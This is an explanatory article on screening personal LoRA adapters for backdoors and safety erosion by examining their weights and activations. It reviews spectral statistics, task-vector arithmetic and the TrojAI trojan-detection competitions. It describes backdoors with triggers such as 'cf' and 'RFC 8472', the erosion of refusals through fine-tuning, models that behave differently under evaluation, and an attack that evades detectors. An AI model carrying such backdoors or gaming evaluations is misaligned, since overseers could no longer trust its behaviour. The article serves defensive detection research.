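# Detecting unsafe changes in personal LoRA adapters by inspecting their weights

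## Personal adapters and what can be checked without testing behaviour

A large language model is normally released as a single version for all users. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller and more specific set of data, can adapt it to each person, for example to draft emails in their style or sort news the way they would. Storing a full copy of the model for each person would take a lot of storage, so developers keep one shared base model, whose weights (its internal numbers) stay frozen, and train a small add-on for each user. The add-on is usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. A personal adapter is a LoRA adapter trained on one user's data.

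Personal adapters are hard to test for safety because there are so many of them. A developer releasing one model can ask it thousands of risky questions and study the answers. A service with a million personal adapters has in effect a million models, each of which may answer those questions slightly differently, and the models change whenever users add to their histories. Testing each one as thoroughly as the base model would take a million times as much work. However, the service has an exact record of how each user's model differs from the base model, in a file of a few megabytes. How much can the service learn about safety from that file alone, and how much more can it learn by running both models on ordinary text and comparing their internal activations?

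### How LoRA stores a change

Language models do most of their computing by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. Take one such matrix, W₀, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of its 16,777,216 entries. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W₀ alone and learning a separate correction, written as the product of two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 4,096 columns. For an input x, the adapted layer computes

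h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction and r is the rank. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each. Together that makes 131,072, or 128 times fewer than the matrix they modify.

Because of this saving, the product BA can change the layer's output only within a space of 16 dimensions out of 4,096, even though it has as many entries as W₀. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs few dimensions, and found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide.

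The weight difference, ΔW, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, which for a LoRA adapter equals (α/r)·BA. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW starts at zero and any later difference from the base model comes from training. The random starting values still affect the final weights, though. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a set of sabotaged adapters on a model with 7 billion parameters, and the random seed explained more of the variation in their weights than the number of sabotaged training examples did. Two adapters trained on the same data can therefore have quite different weights.

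An operator whose service uses one adapter can add BA into W₀ once and run the merged matrix with no extra delay. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that when many users send requests at once, each with a different adapter, the server can batch the shared multiplication by W₀ but cannot merge the users' separate corrections into it. Keeping adapters separate also saves storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 gigabytes as one base model plus adapters, against 35 terabytes as full copies. It also makes inspection easier, because ΔW is already in a small file and nobody has to subtract one full model from another to get it.

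### Personal adapters in research and in products

Researchers do build one adapter per user, a design they call One-PEFT-Per-User. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) ran this design on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 4.19 million adapter parameters per user, and projected 8.6 gigabytes of storage for 1,024 users, or about 8.4 megabytes each. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that trains and stores an adapter for each user to turn AI-edited text back into that user's own style. These experiments involve few users. Most of Sui and colleagues' tasks have about 100 target users, and Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, tested on at most 200 per task.

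The main obstacle to training a separate adapter for each user is the computation required, which Tan and colleagues call prohibitive in systems with millions of users. They instead use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes in a summary of the user's history and produces the whole adapter in one pass, 33 times faster than training one. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, mostly from Google, 2026) applies the same idea on phones, where memory barely fits the model itself and fine-tuning is infeasible. The adapter is generated on the device and stays there. A company that personalised its model this way might hold neither the adapters nor the data used to generate them, so any check would have to run on the phone or examine the shared hypernetwork.

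Sui and colleagues reduce the personal part furthest. On four tasks, they took 32 output directions from one group of users' adapters. These captured 54 to 68 percent of the "energy" (the squared size) of other users' adapters, while 32 random directions captured less than 1 percent. Their own system therefore keeps nearly everything in shared components and fits eight numbers per user. If personalisation develops this way, there will be almost nothing to inspect for each user, and most of the risk will be in shared components that an operator can feasibly test in the ordinary way. The overlap between users is also mildly encouraging for screening conventional adapters, because harmless adapters that resemble one another form a baseline against which an unusual one could stand out. However, the overlap was measured between users within the same task, and a general assistant's users would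 have less in common.

Serving systems typically keep thousands of adapters, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). The one company it describes uses hundreds of adapters across hundreds of products with millions of customers, which amounts to an adapter per service. The start-up Engram comes closer to an adapter per person. Its founders said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train a model for each team inside the workspaces of partners such as Notion and Microsoft, with LoRA among their tools. They start with teams because teams have collected more text, and they plan to target every person's computer and phone later. ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized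 AI*. Storing notes doesn't require changing the weights.

A fleet of a million personal adapters is still a projection. Researchers have estimated its cost, and at least one funded company is working towards it, but none of these accounts describes one in operation. The existing large collections are public. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters by Lelle's account, most of them made by strangers for a particular task. Research on detecting bad adapters has developed around adapters of this kind.

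### Three levels of access

A weight-only screen reads the adapter file and never runs the model. For example, in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) rebuild ΔW for four matrices in a single layer, reduce each to five summary numbers, and train a simple classifier to decide from those twenty numbers whether someone has tampered with the adapter. Most of the summary numbers are spectral statistics, computed from the singular values of ΔW. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and changes the output along one direction, and each piece's singular value is its strength. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values per matrix, so a short list shows whether one direction dominates the change or many share it.

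To compare activations, the checker runs the base model and the adapted model on the same ordinary text, such as encyclopaedia articles or routine conversations, and records the activations, which are the internal numbers each model computes. Consistent differences between the two sets show where the adapter alters the processing. The text need not involve anything dangerous, and nobody reads the models' output. However, the method takes computing time for every adapter, and it can miss a change that matters only for inputs unlike the chosen text, because the activations may hardly differ.

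Behavioural testing means prompting the adapted model and judging its answers. Unlike the other two methods, it measures conduct directly, but only on the prompts the tester thought of. In one of Lelle's experiments, the hidden trigger was a citation of a particular internet standard, "RFC 8472". The finished adapter misbehaved on 96 percent of tests with any RFC citation, but on only 17 percent of tests with citations of other standards bodies in the same form. A tester who tried various official-looking references but no RFCs would have seen little of this misbehaviour. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues add that some models behave differently when an input looks like an evaluation, which would make a clean result harder to trust.

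The checks that don't require behavioural tests are therefore weight-only screens and activation comparisons. Both can run on every adapter without a list of dangerous questions or a judge for the answers. Behavioural testing is still needed to find out whether an alarm from either check was right.

### What might have changed

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Lelle built one into an adapter meant to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. This took only 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones. When the trigger phrase came first, the finished adapter classified every malicious prompt in the test as harmless. Without the trigger, it was still about 96 percent accurate, so ordinary accuracy checks would have found nothing wrong.

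Safety erosion is the weakening of refusals or other trained safeguards through fine-tuning, and it can happen without an attacker. Suppose a service trains an adapter on someone's harmless emails, film ratings and shopping lists. The training rewards the model for sounding like that person but not for continuing to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals may weaken as a result, and the user may never notice.

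The third possibility is a broad shift in behaviour after narrow training. The model is trained to do one specific thing, perhaps to write code carelessly, and its behaviour then changes in areas the training data never covered. Unlike a backdoor, this shift has no trigger. It also differs from erosion because the model may start to behave badly without being asked.

Weight-only research has mostly looked for backdoors because of the setting it assumes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that a stranger publishes an adapter and that the defender has the file but neither the training data nor the trigger. An operator of personal adapters, by contrast, usually runs the training itself on data it holds, and can inspect both. Its users have little reason to sabotage their own assistants. But every adapter has been fine-tuned on data that nobody chose with safety in mind, so the main change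 to expect is safety erosion. Backdoors remain possible because a personal history contains text that other people wrote, and Sui and colleagues warn that personalisation can pick up manipulation in user data. An attacker who got a couple of dozen messages into someone's training set would be working at about the scale of Lelle's experiment.

A detector built for backdoors won't necessarily find erosion. Puertolas Merenciano et al. expect a backdoor to show up in the weights because it ties one trigger to one response, and such a simple link can dominate the update. Erosion has no such link, so there is no obvious reason for it to show up the same way. The usual benchmarks for personal adapters don't help either. Tan et al. and Sui et al. score their systems mainly on classification accuracy, rating error and word overlap with what the user wrote, and none of these scores would change if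 the model stopped refusing harmful requests.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each adapter a score and leave the operator to choose a cut-off. AUROC, which many papers call AUC, doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the detector gives a random bad adapter a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. At a given cut-off, the false positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that the detector flags, and recall is the share of bad ones that it flags.

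Lelle used these measures to compare a weight-only statistic with a behavioural detector on the same 34 adapters. The behavioural detector reached an AUROC of 1.0 when its test prompts included phrases close to the trigger. Without such phrases, its AUROC fell to about 0.92, and it caught 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters with no false positives. The weight-only statistic, which measures how unevenly the size of the update varies across the model's layers, scored 1.0 without running the model and flagged the adapters that the behavioural detector had missed. It lost this advantage when the base model changed, while the behavioural detector still worked without retuning. The two methods failed under different conditions, which is a reason to use both, though 34 adapters is a small sample.

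Small samples matter most for the false positive rate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no false positives for any of their three base models, with 50 harmless test adapters for each. But a screen that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless adapters would still have about an 8 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 50. That error rate may be tolerable for a developer vetting a single download, but it would produce about 50,000 false alarms across a million harmless personal adapters.

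The probability that a flagged adapter is unsafe also depends on prevalence, the share of adapters in the fleet that are unsafe. AUROC and the false positive rate do not change with prevalence, but when unsafe adapters are very rare, even an accurate screen flags mostly harmless ones. Half of the test adapters in that experiment carried a backdoor. Among real personal adapters, the share with a planted backdoor is presumably tiny, while the share with some safety erosion could be large. Neither share can be estimated from a benchmark whose proportion of unsafe adapters was set in advance.

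## What the mathematics of a weight difference can and cannot show

An adapter file holds the matrices A and B, and the obvious way to compare two adapters is to compare those numbers. That doesn't work, because many different pairs of matrices give exactly the same model. Take any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns. Replace B by BG and A by G⁻¹A, and the product stays the same:

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

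Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix G, leaves ΔW unchanged. Every number in the file may have changed, yet the model responds to every prompt as before. In the simplest case, G doubles B and halves A. Other choices of G mix the columns of B, so that neither matrix resembles the original. A screen therefore has to compare ΔW, or quantities that depend only on ΔW.

An experiment by Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, shows the size of this effect. They trained 2,000 adapters for a small language model on different selections of science questions, then trained neural networks to predict each adapter's test accuracy from its weights. A network given A and B as stored explained about 11 percent of the variation in accuracy, while a network of the same type given only the singular values of ΔW explained 98 percent. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026),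 in *W2T*, got a similar result when they applied random matrices G to finished adapters. Their predictions stayed stable if they first converted each adapter to a standard form of ΔW, and became unreliable if they did not. *LoRA-Muon* (2026), which proposes a training method for adapters, proves that G also does not change the set of output directions that B spans or the set of input directions that A spans.

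Working with ΔW removes only this one source of spurious difference. The random starting values that mattered so much in Lelle's experiment still affect ΔW. If adapters in the fleet use different values of α, the comparison must also include the scaling factor α/r, because otherwise two files with the same A and B but different α would appear to make equally strong changes.

### Getting the singular values cheaply

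Multiplying out BA for one layer gives a matrix with 16.8 million entries, and finding its singular values directly is slow. Since ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, there is an exact shortcut, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues credit to a 2011 paper by Halko, Martinsson and Tropp. It relies on the reduced QR decomposition, which splits a tall matrix into a matrix of the same shape, whose columns are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and a small square matrix. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the steps are:

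1. Write B = QR, where Q is 4,096 by 16 and R is 16 by 16.
2. Turn A on its side to get Aᵀ, and write Aᵀ = PS, where P and S have the same shapes as Q and R.
3. Substitute both into the product, so that BA = Q(RSᵀ)Pᵀ.
4. Compute the singular values of the 16-by-16 matrix M = RSᵀ, and multiply them by α/r.

Q and P move vectors between the 16-dimensional and 4,096-dimensional spaces without stretching them, so M has the same non-zero singular values as BA.

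The direct calculation takes roughly 268 million operations (4,096 × 4,096 × 16), while the shortcut takes about 2.1 million. Han and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds for the direct calculation and 0.78 milliseconds for the shortcut, and the results differed only by rounding error.

The shortcut also works on parts of a matrix. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) cuts B into horizontal blocks, one for each attention head (the parallel units a layer uses to relate words to one another), and computes separate singular values for each block. With 32 heads and 16 numbers per head, this summarizes a matrix of 16.8 million entries in 512 numbers.

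### The spectral statistics

Detectors usually reduce the singular values to a few statistics that are easy to compare across adapters. The table lists the common ones, where σ is a singular value, σ₁ is the largest, and p is each singular value's share of their sum. The last three columns show the results for three imaginary weight differences, each with two non-zero singular values.

| Statistic | Formula | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 30 and 10 |
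|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Frobenius norm | √(sum of σ²) | 3.16 | 2.83 | 31.62 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (sum of σ) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | −(sum of p ln p) | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Effective rank | e^entropy | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Stable rank | (sum of σ²) / σ₁² | 1.11 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

With singular values 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.56. The effective rank is e^0.56, or about 1.75, so the change is spread about as widely as one with 1.75 equally strong directions. The stable rank is (9 + 1) / 9 = 1.11. It is lower because squaring the singular values makes the weaker direction count for less.

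The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm measure the size of a change. The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Concentration, entropy and the two ranks measure shape. They do not change when ΔW is multiplied by ten, so they are the same in the column for 3 and 1 as in the column for 30 and 10.

Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers, and two detectors apply it to different quantities. Pitzalis and colleagues compute it from the singular values. This is uninformative when there are only two, because any two different numbers have the same kurtosis. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute it from the entries of ΔW, which captures differences that the singular values miss. For example, one ΔW might have a single non-zero entry equal to 1, while another has rank one and every entry equal to plus or minus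 1/4,096. Both have a single non-zero singular value of 1, but the kurtosis of the entries is about 16.8 million for the first matrix and 1 for the second. The kurtosis of the entries cannot be computed from the small matrix M alone, because M does not contain the entries of ΔW.

### Why a backdoor might leave a concentrated spectrum

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect poisoned adapters to have high concentration and low entropy. One of their backdoors makes the model output "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf", a rule that a single singular direction can carry. An adapter that learns to solve maths problems has to adjust many things at once, so its change should spread over more directions. Pitzalis and colleagues add that a backdoor has to override the model's normal behaviour, and that the model usually learns it from a few very influential examples.

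There is some evidence that the shape of a weight change is more informative than its size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models and tested how well each statistic separated them on its own. Concentration had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83 and entropy 0.75 to 0.82, while the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm scored only 0.57 to 0.65. The kurtosis of the entries scored 0.79 to 0.98. These scores are somewhat generous, because the researchers gave a statistic the same credit whether it tended to be higher or lower in poisoned adapters. They did this because the direction can differ between base models. Where it does, the explanation that a single dominant rule concentrates the spectrum cannot be right for both models.

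The bigger problem is that harmless training can also teach a single simple rule. If a user's emails all end with the same sign-off, an adapter trained on them has to learn "at the end of a message, write this", which is about as simple as "when you see cf, write HACKED". Personal adapters may be especially prone to this, since personalisation is meant to pick up one person's habits. The benchmark is a weak test of this possibility because the harmless adapters in its final test were trained on two collections of general instructions, a set of maths problems and a reading-comprehension set, all of which demand varied answers.

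A backdoor can also change the weights less than the adapter's ordinary task does. In that benchmark, poisoned examples made up between 1 and 5 percent of the training data, and the rest taught the ordinary task. If that task needs a large change to the weights, it may account for the strongest direction, with the trigger rule in a weaker one. An attacker who knows about the screen could try to cause this deliberately.

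Singular values also depend heavily on how much training an adapter has had. Putterman and colleagues trained 2,046 adapters for an image generator on different numbers of pictures, then used several kinds of predictor to infer the number from the weights. The predictor given only singular values was right 73 percent of the time, and the next best 47 percent. On the language-model adapters, singular values predicted the final training objective on held-out data almost perfectly. Among personal adapters, someone with ten years of messages would probably have different spectral statistics from someone who joined last week, for reasons unrelated to safety. An operator would at least need to compare users with similar amounts of data.

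The same predictor was much worse at identifying what the pictures showed. It was 66 percent accurate at predicting which of ten kinds of object had appeared in an adapter's training data, where guessing gives about 50 percent. A predictor that used the directions in ΔW as well as the strengths reached 90 percent.

### Why the statistics cannot tell a change from its opposite

This weakness has a mathematical cause. A rank-16 weight difference for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 130,816 independent numbers, which is the 131,072 in A and B minus the 256 that the choice of G makes redundant. Only 16 of them are singular values. The rest determine the singular vectors, which are the input and output directions that the singular values scale.

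The clearest example of what goes missing is the sign of the change. Any weight difference can be written as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each v is an input direction and each u is the output direction that goes with it. Singular values are never negative, so when every entry of ΔW changes sign, the minus signs have to go into the directions:

−ΔW = σ₁(−u₁)v₁ᵀ + σ₂(−u₂)v₂ᵀ + …

ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values. The largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the entropy, the effective rank, the stable rank and the kurtosis of the singular values depend only on those values, so they are identical for both matrices. The kurtosis of the entries is also identical, because it uses even powers of each entry's distance from the mean, and changing the sign of a distance doesn't change its even powers.

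Flipping the sign of every number in B reverses the weight change an adapter makes. Putterman and colleagues observed that negating one of the two factors leaves the singular values unchanged but can completely change what the model does. A classifier that uses only singular values must therefore give the original and negated adapters the same score, however many labelled examples it has trained on.

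Shuffling the rows of ΔW also preserves the singular values and the set of entries, so every statistic computed from them stays the same, even though the adapter now alters the wrong parts of the layer's output. A shuffled adapter would presumably be broken, but a negated one can be a working model with the opposite tendency, and researchers have produced such models in work on task vectors.

### Adding and subtracting a behaviour

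A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before, across all layers. For a LoRA adapter, it is the collection of all its ΔW matrices. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They found that adding a multiple of this vector to the original model's weights, or subtracting it, changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

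The most relevant experiment in "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic internet comments. The vector is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. An automatic classifier scored a thousand texts from each version of the model for toxicity. The original model produced toxic text 4.8 percent of the time. Adding the vector, which gives the fine-tuned model, raised the figure to 57 percent. Subtracting it from the original model lowered the figure to 0.8 percent, with little loss of general language ability. Using a random vector of the same size in each layer, as a control, left the figure at 4.8 percent.

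Spectral statistics would be nearly identical for the first two edits, although one made toxic text about twelve times as common and the other made it six times rarer. Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength of each edit on separate data, so the added and subtracted vectors may have differed in length, and therefore in largest singular value and Frobenius norm, but not in concentration, entropy or ranks. Size alone is also a poor guide, because the random vector was as large as the toxic one and had no effect on toxicity.

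Subtraction worked less well in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), where it could not effectively reduce toxicity in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's explanation is that part of the toxic vector also appears in vectors from harmless fine-tuning, so subtracting all of it removes useful abilities. Removing what the toxic vector shared with seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, before subtracting it gave better results.

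Sui and colleagues found that users' personal adapters overlap heavily within a task, so the largest directions in a given ΔW may reflect what all the adapters learned, such as the format of the training examples. An operator could try removing the shared part before computing statistics, since the remainder might be more specific to the user. That would not recover the sign, though, because the statistics would still be the same for the remainder and its negative.

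Users are unlikely to upload exact negatives of each other's adapters, but their histories can push a model in opposite directions, for instance towards more or less caution about medical questions. If the two changes have a similar size and shape, their spectral statistics will be similar too. A classifier might still work in practice if unsafe adapters differ from safe ones in size or shape, which only experiments can show.

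### Backdoors as separate directions

Task vectors can also help test whether a backdoor occupies its own part of a weight difference. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They poisoned 3 percent of the training images with one of three triggers: a small square patch, a layer of noise, or a slight warping. The resulting models classified normal images well but assigned images with the trigger to a category the attacker had chosen.

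To isolate the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each poisoned model a little further on 2,000 images that all carried the trigger. They used the resulting change in the weights as an estimate of the trigger's direction and subtracted a multiple of it from the poisoned model. Across three datasets and three triggers, this removed about 98 percent or more of the attack's success, while the models kept 95 to 99 percent of their accuracy on normal images.

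They then tested whether the two behaviours were separate. They subtracted the trigger part from the whole change between the original and poisoned models, and called the rest the clean part. A model with both parts behaved much like a model with only the clean part on normal images, and much like a model with only the trigger part on triggered images. The trigger direction they extracted from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also removed at least 95 percent of the same attack's success in models trained on two other datasets, although in one case it reduced the model's normal accuracy by 16 percent.

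This is good evidence that common backdoors behave as distinct directions in the weights of one kind of vision model, but weaker support for screening adapters. The researchers fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, whereas an adapter has to fit its whole change into a few directions, and language models may behave differently. Their method also needs examples of the trigger. For defenders who have none, they used a tool that reconstructs a likely trigger by running the model on clean images. The method then removed most of the effect of the three standard attacks, but the patch attack still worked 15 percent of the time on a larger version of CLIP. The tool cannot detect a fourth attack, which was designed specifically against CLIP.

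A weight-only screen works from the sum of the clean part and the trigger part, without the trigger or a reconstruction of it, and the sum alone doesn't determine the two parts. Suppose that in one layer the clean part is a single direction of strength 3 and the trigger part is a single direction of strength 1. If the two are perpendicular in both their inputs and their outputs, the singular values are 3 and 1, as in the worked example. They are the same if the strengths are swapped, or if both directions come from harmless habits.

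The two parts can also merge into one non-zero singular value, √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, if they respond to perpendicular input directions but change the output along the same direction. The concentration then rises from 0.75 to its maximum of 1, even though the adapter contains the same two behaviours at the same strengths.

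## Competitions in detecting trojaned networks

A classifier trained on enough backdoored and harmless weight differences might learn to tell them apart, even though no formula does. The largest tests of this idea have been competitions. The organisers train many networks, plant a trojan in some of them, and publish part of the collection with labels. Entrants use these labelled networks to build detectors. The organisers then run each detector on networks with secret labels and rank the entrants by score.

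Entrants in these competitions had much the same task as an operator screening personal adapters, since they got a network's weights but not its trigger or its poisoned training examples. The people who knew which networks were trojaned also did not build the detectors, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, made both their detector and the adapters they tested it on. This makes competitions the closest independent test of classifying networks from their weights. However, entrants could also run the networks, and nearly all the networks were complete models rather than adapters.

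### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 and started work in 2020. The programme was designed for organisations that obtain a finished model from someone else and cannot see how it was trained. IARPA's web page for the programme, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians but has also learned, without its users knowing, to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Arm, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) led the teams that built detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the tests with three partners.

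In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 networks in 27 datasets, roughly half of them trojaned. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds moved to models that judge the sentiment of a text or answer questions about it, then to object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and in 2024 to large language models. Only 194 of the networks, about 1 percent, are large language models.

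Each round normally had a labeled public training set, a hidden test set, and a second hidden set. Teams could submit a detector for scoring on the test set about every 12 hours, which let them improve their scores by trial and error. The second hidden set showed how much they had overfitted to the test set. Teams packaged each detector as software that ran unattended on NIST's machines without internet access, so nobody could inspect a suspicious network by hand.

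The organisers planted a trojan in an image classifier by adding a coloured polygon to some training pictures, such as photographs of traffic signs, and changing their labels. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others changed the whole picture, for example with a sepia tint. For text, the trigger was a word or short phrase.

The organisers trained networks from random starting weights whenever feasible, because this made detection harder. Networks trained from different starting weights end up very different from one another, which makes a trojan hard to see. When the organisers fine-tuned many networks from one source model, the weights moved little, and a detector could examine the difference from the source. Reese and colleagues write that this made the problem significantly easier. Personal adapters all share one base model, so in this respect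 an operator has the easier version of the problem.

At first NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the higher the probability given to it. Giving a clean network a 90 percent chance of being trojaned incurs a penalty of 2.3, and a 99.9 percent chance incurs 6.9, although both would lead to the same mistaken rejection. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to cap them to avoid the worst penalties. NIST then made AUROC the main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the networks.

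### Weight analysis

The early weight detectors were simple. In 2021, researchers at the University of California, San Diego showed that some trojans can be detected from a classifier's final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends any input to one target class, the network has to assign a much wider range of inputs to that class than to the others, and the class's row accumulates unusually large positive weights. The detector sums each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme sum and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the sums. If nine of the sums range from 1 to 2 and the tenth is 5, the result is 3/4, or 0.75, which marks the tenth class as a likely target.

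This test needs no labelled networks, although a labelled set helps to choose the threshold. It does not transfer well to LoRA adapters, which usually leave a language model's final layer unchanged. That layer also has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and a trojan may produce a whole sentence, so there may be no single target token to look for.

Later TrojAI teams trained classifiers instead. The ICSI team's method has four steps:

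1. For each weight matrix in a network, compute summary numbers such as the minimum, mean, spread, norms and singular values.
2. Join these numbers into one long row that describes the whole network.
3. Train a standard classifier, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), on the rows from the labelled networks.
4. Compute the same row for an unknown network and let the classifier score it.

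The ICSI detector processed each round in 9 to 50 minutes, except for one object-detection round that took about 34 hours because the team computed singular values for many matrices.

Another method in the final report applies a linear classifier to the weights themselves instead of to summary numbers. It subtracts a clean reference model from each network, puts the matrices on a common scale, picks the 25 most informative matrices, and keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from trojaned networks. Subtracting the reference raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of object detectors, but made no difference on two sets of game-playing agents. These gains are direct evidence for using ΔW instead of the full weights.

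A classifier that reads individual weights can also distinguish a weight difference from its negative, which spectral statistics cannot do. But a given position in the matrix has to mean the same thing in every network. Networks trained from different random weights don't meet this condition, because the same function can end up in different units. On handwritten-digit classifiers from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, the linear method scored 0.54, barely above chance. Sorting the weights in each matrix by size raised the score to 0.87. However, sorting discards the weights' positions, and it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture in a TrojAI image round where positions were already informative. Adapters on a shared base model are more like the networks in that TrojAI round, so the positions in ΔW should be worth keeping.

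Reese and colleagues also report that the ICSI team's weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They suggest that a large model has more spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a trojan without any of them standing out. They also warn that larger models yield more summary numbers, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. An adapter for a large model adds few new parameters, which may reduce both problems, but the TrojAI experiments did not test this.

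### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the trojan. For an image classifier, the basic version works like this:

1. Choose a class that an attacker might have picked as the target.
2. Take a few clean images and add a blank patch to each.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of the target class, and change the pixels in the direction that raises it. Repeat many times, with a penalty that keeps the patch small.
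4. Do the same for every other class.
5. Flag the network if one class is much easier to reach than the rest, for instance because a tiny patch is enough.

Trying every class is slow. K-Arm, a method from the Purdue University team, focuses on classes where the patch is already small or shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two well-known earlier tools. Scanning object detectors took even longer because each picture has many boxes to try. One TrojAI round allowed 10 minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours.

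Text adds another difficulty because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those instead. It then checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest probabilities. The Purdue team tested it on 3,839 text models and reported an AUROC of around 0.9.

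Trigger inversion can produce the trigger itself, which is much better evidence than a classifier's score. But it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it can fail when several triggers lead to the same target. Members of the programme also built an attack, GRASP, that evades gradient-based trigger inversion.

### Which strategy won

In the nine rounds between June 2020 and January 2022, the best trigger-inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.95. The table shows AUROC for later rounds. A dash means the final report's results tables for that strategy have no score for the round. Different teams produced the columns, so small differences between them mean little.

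| Round | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear classifier on weights | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game playing, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Game playing (randomised), August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
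| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| Llama 2, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but the results in the table are more mixed. Weight analysis matched or beat trigger inversion in several rounds, and some entries in the last column aren't strictly trigger inversion. For example, for the game-playing agents, SRI measured how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affected its decisions, and did not reconstruct a trigger.

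The two object-detection rounds are the most informative for screening adapters. The linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 in the 2022 round to 0.52 in the 2023 round. The Purdue team point out that the 2022 round used one dataset and two model designs, which favoured classifiers trained on labelled networks, while the 2023 round mixed datasets and designs. Personal adapters on one base model share a single design, which should help a weight classifier, but every user's data is different, which is closer to the 2023 round.

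### The Llama 2 round

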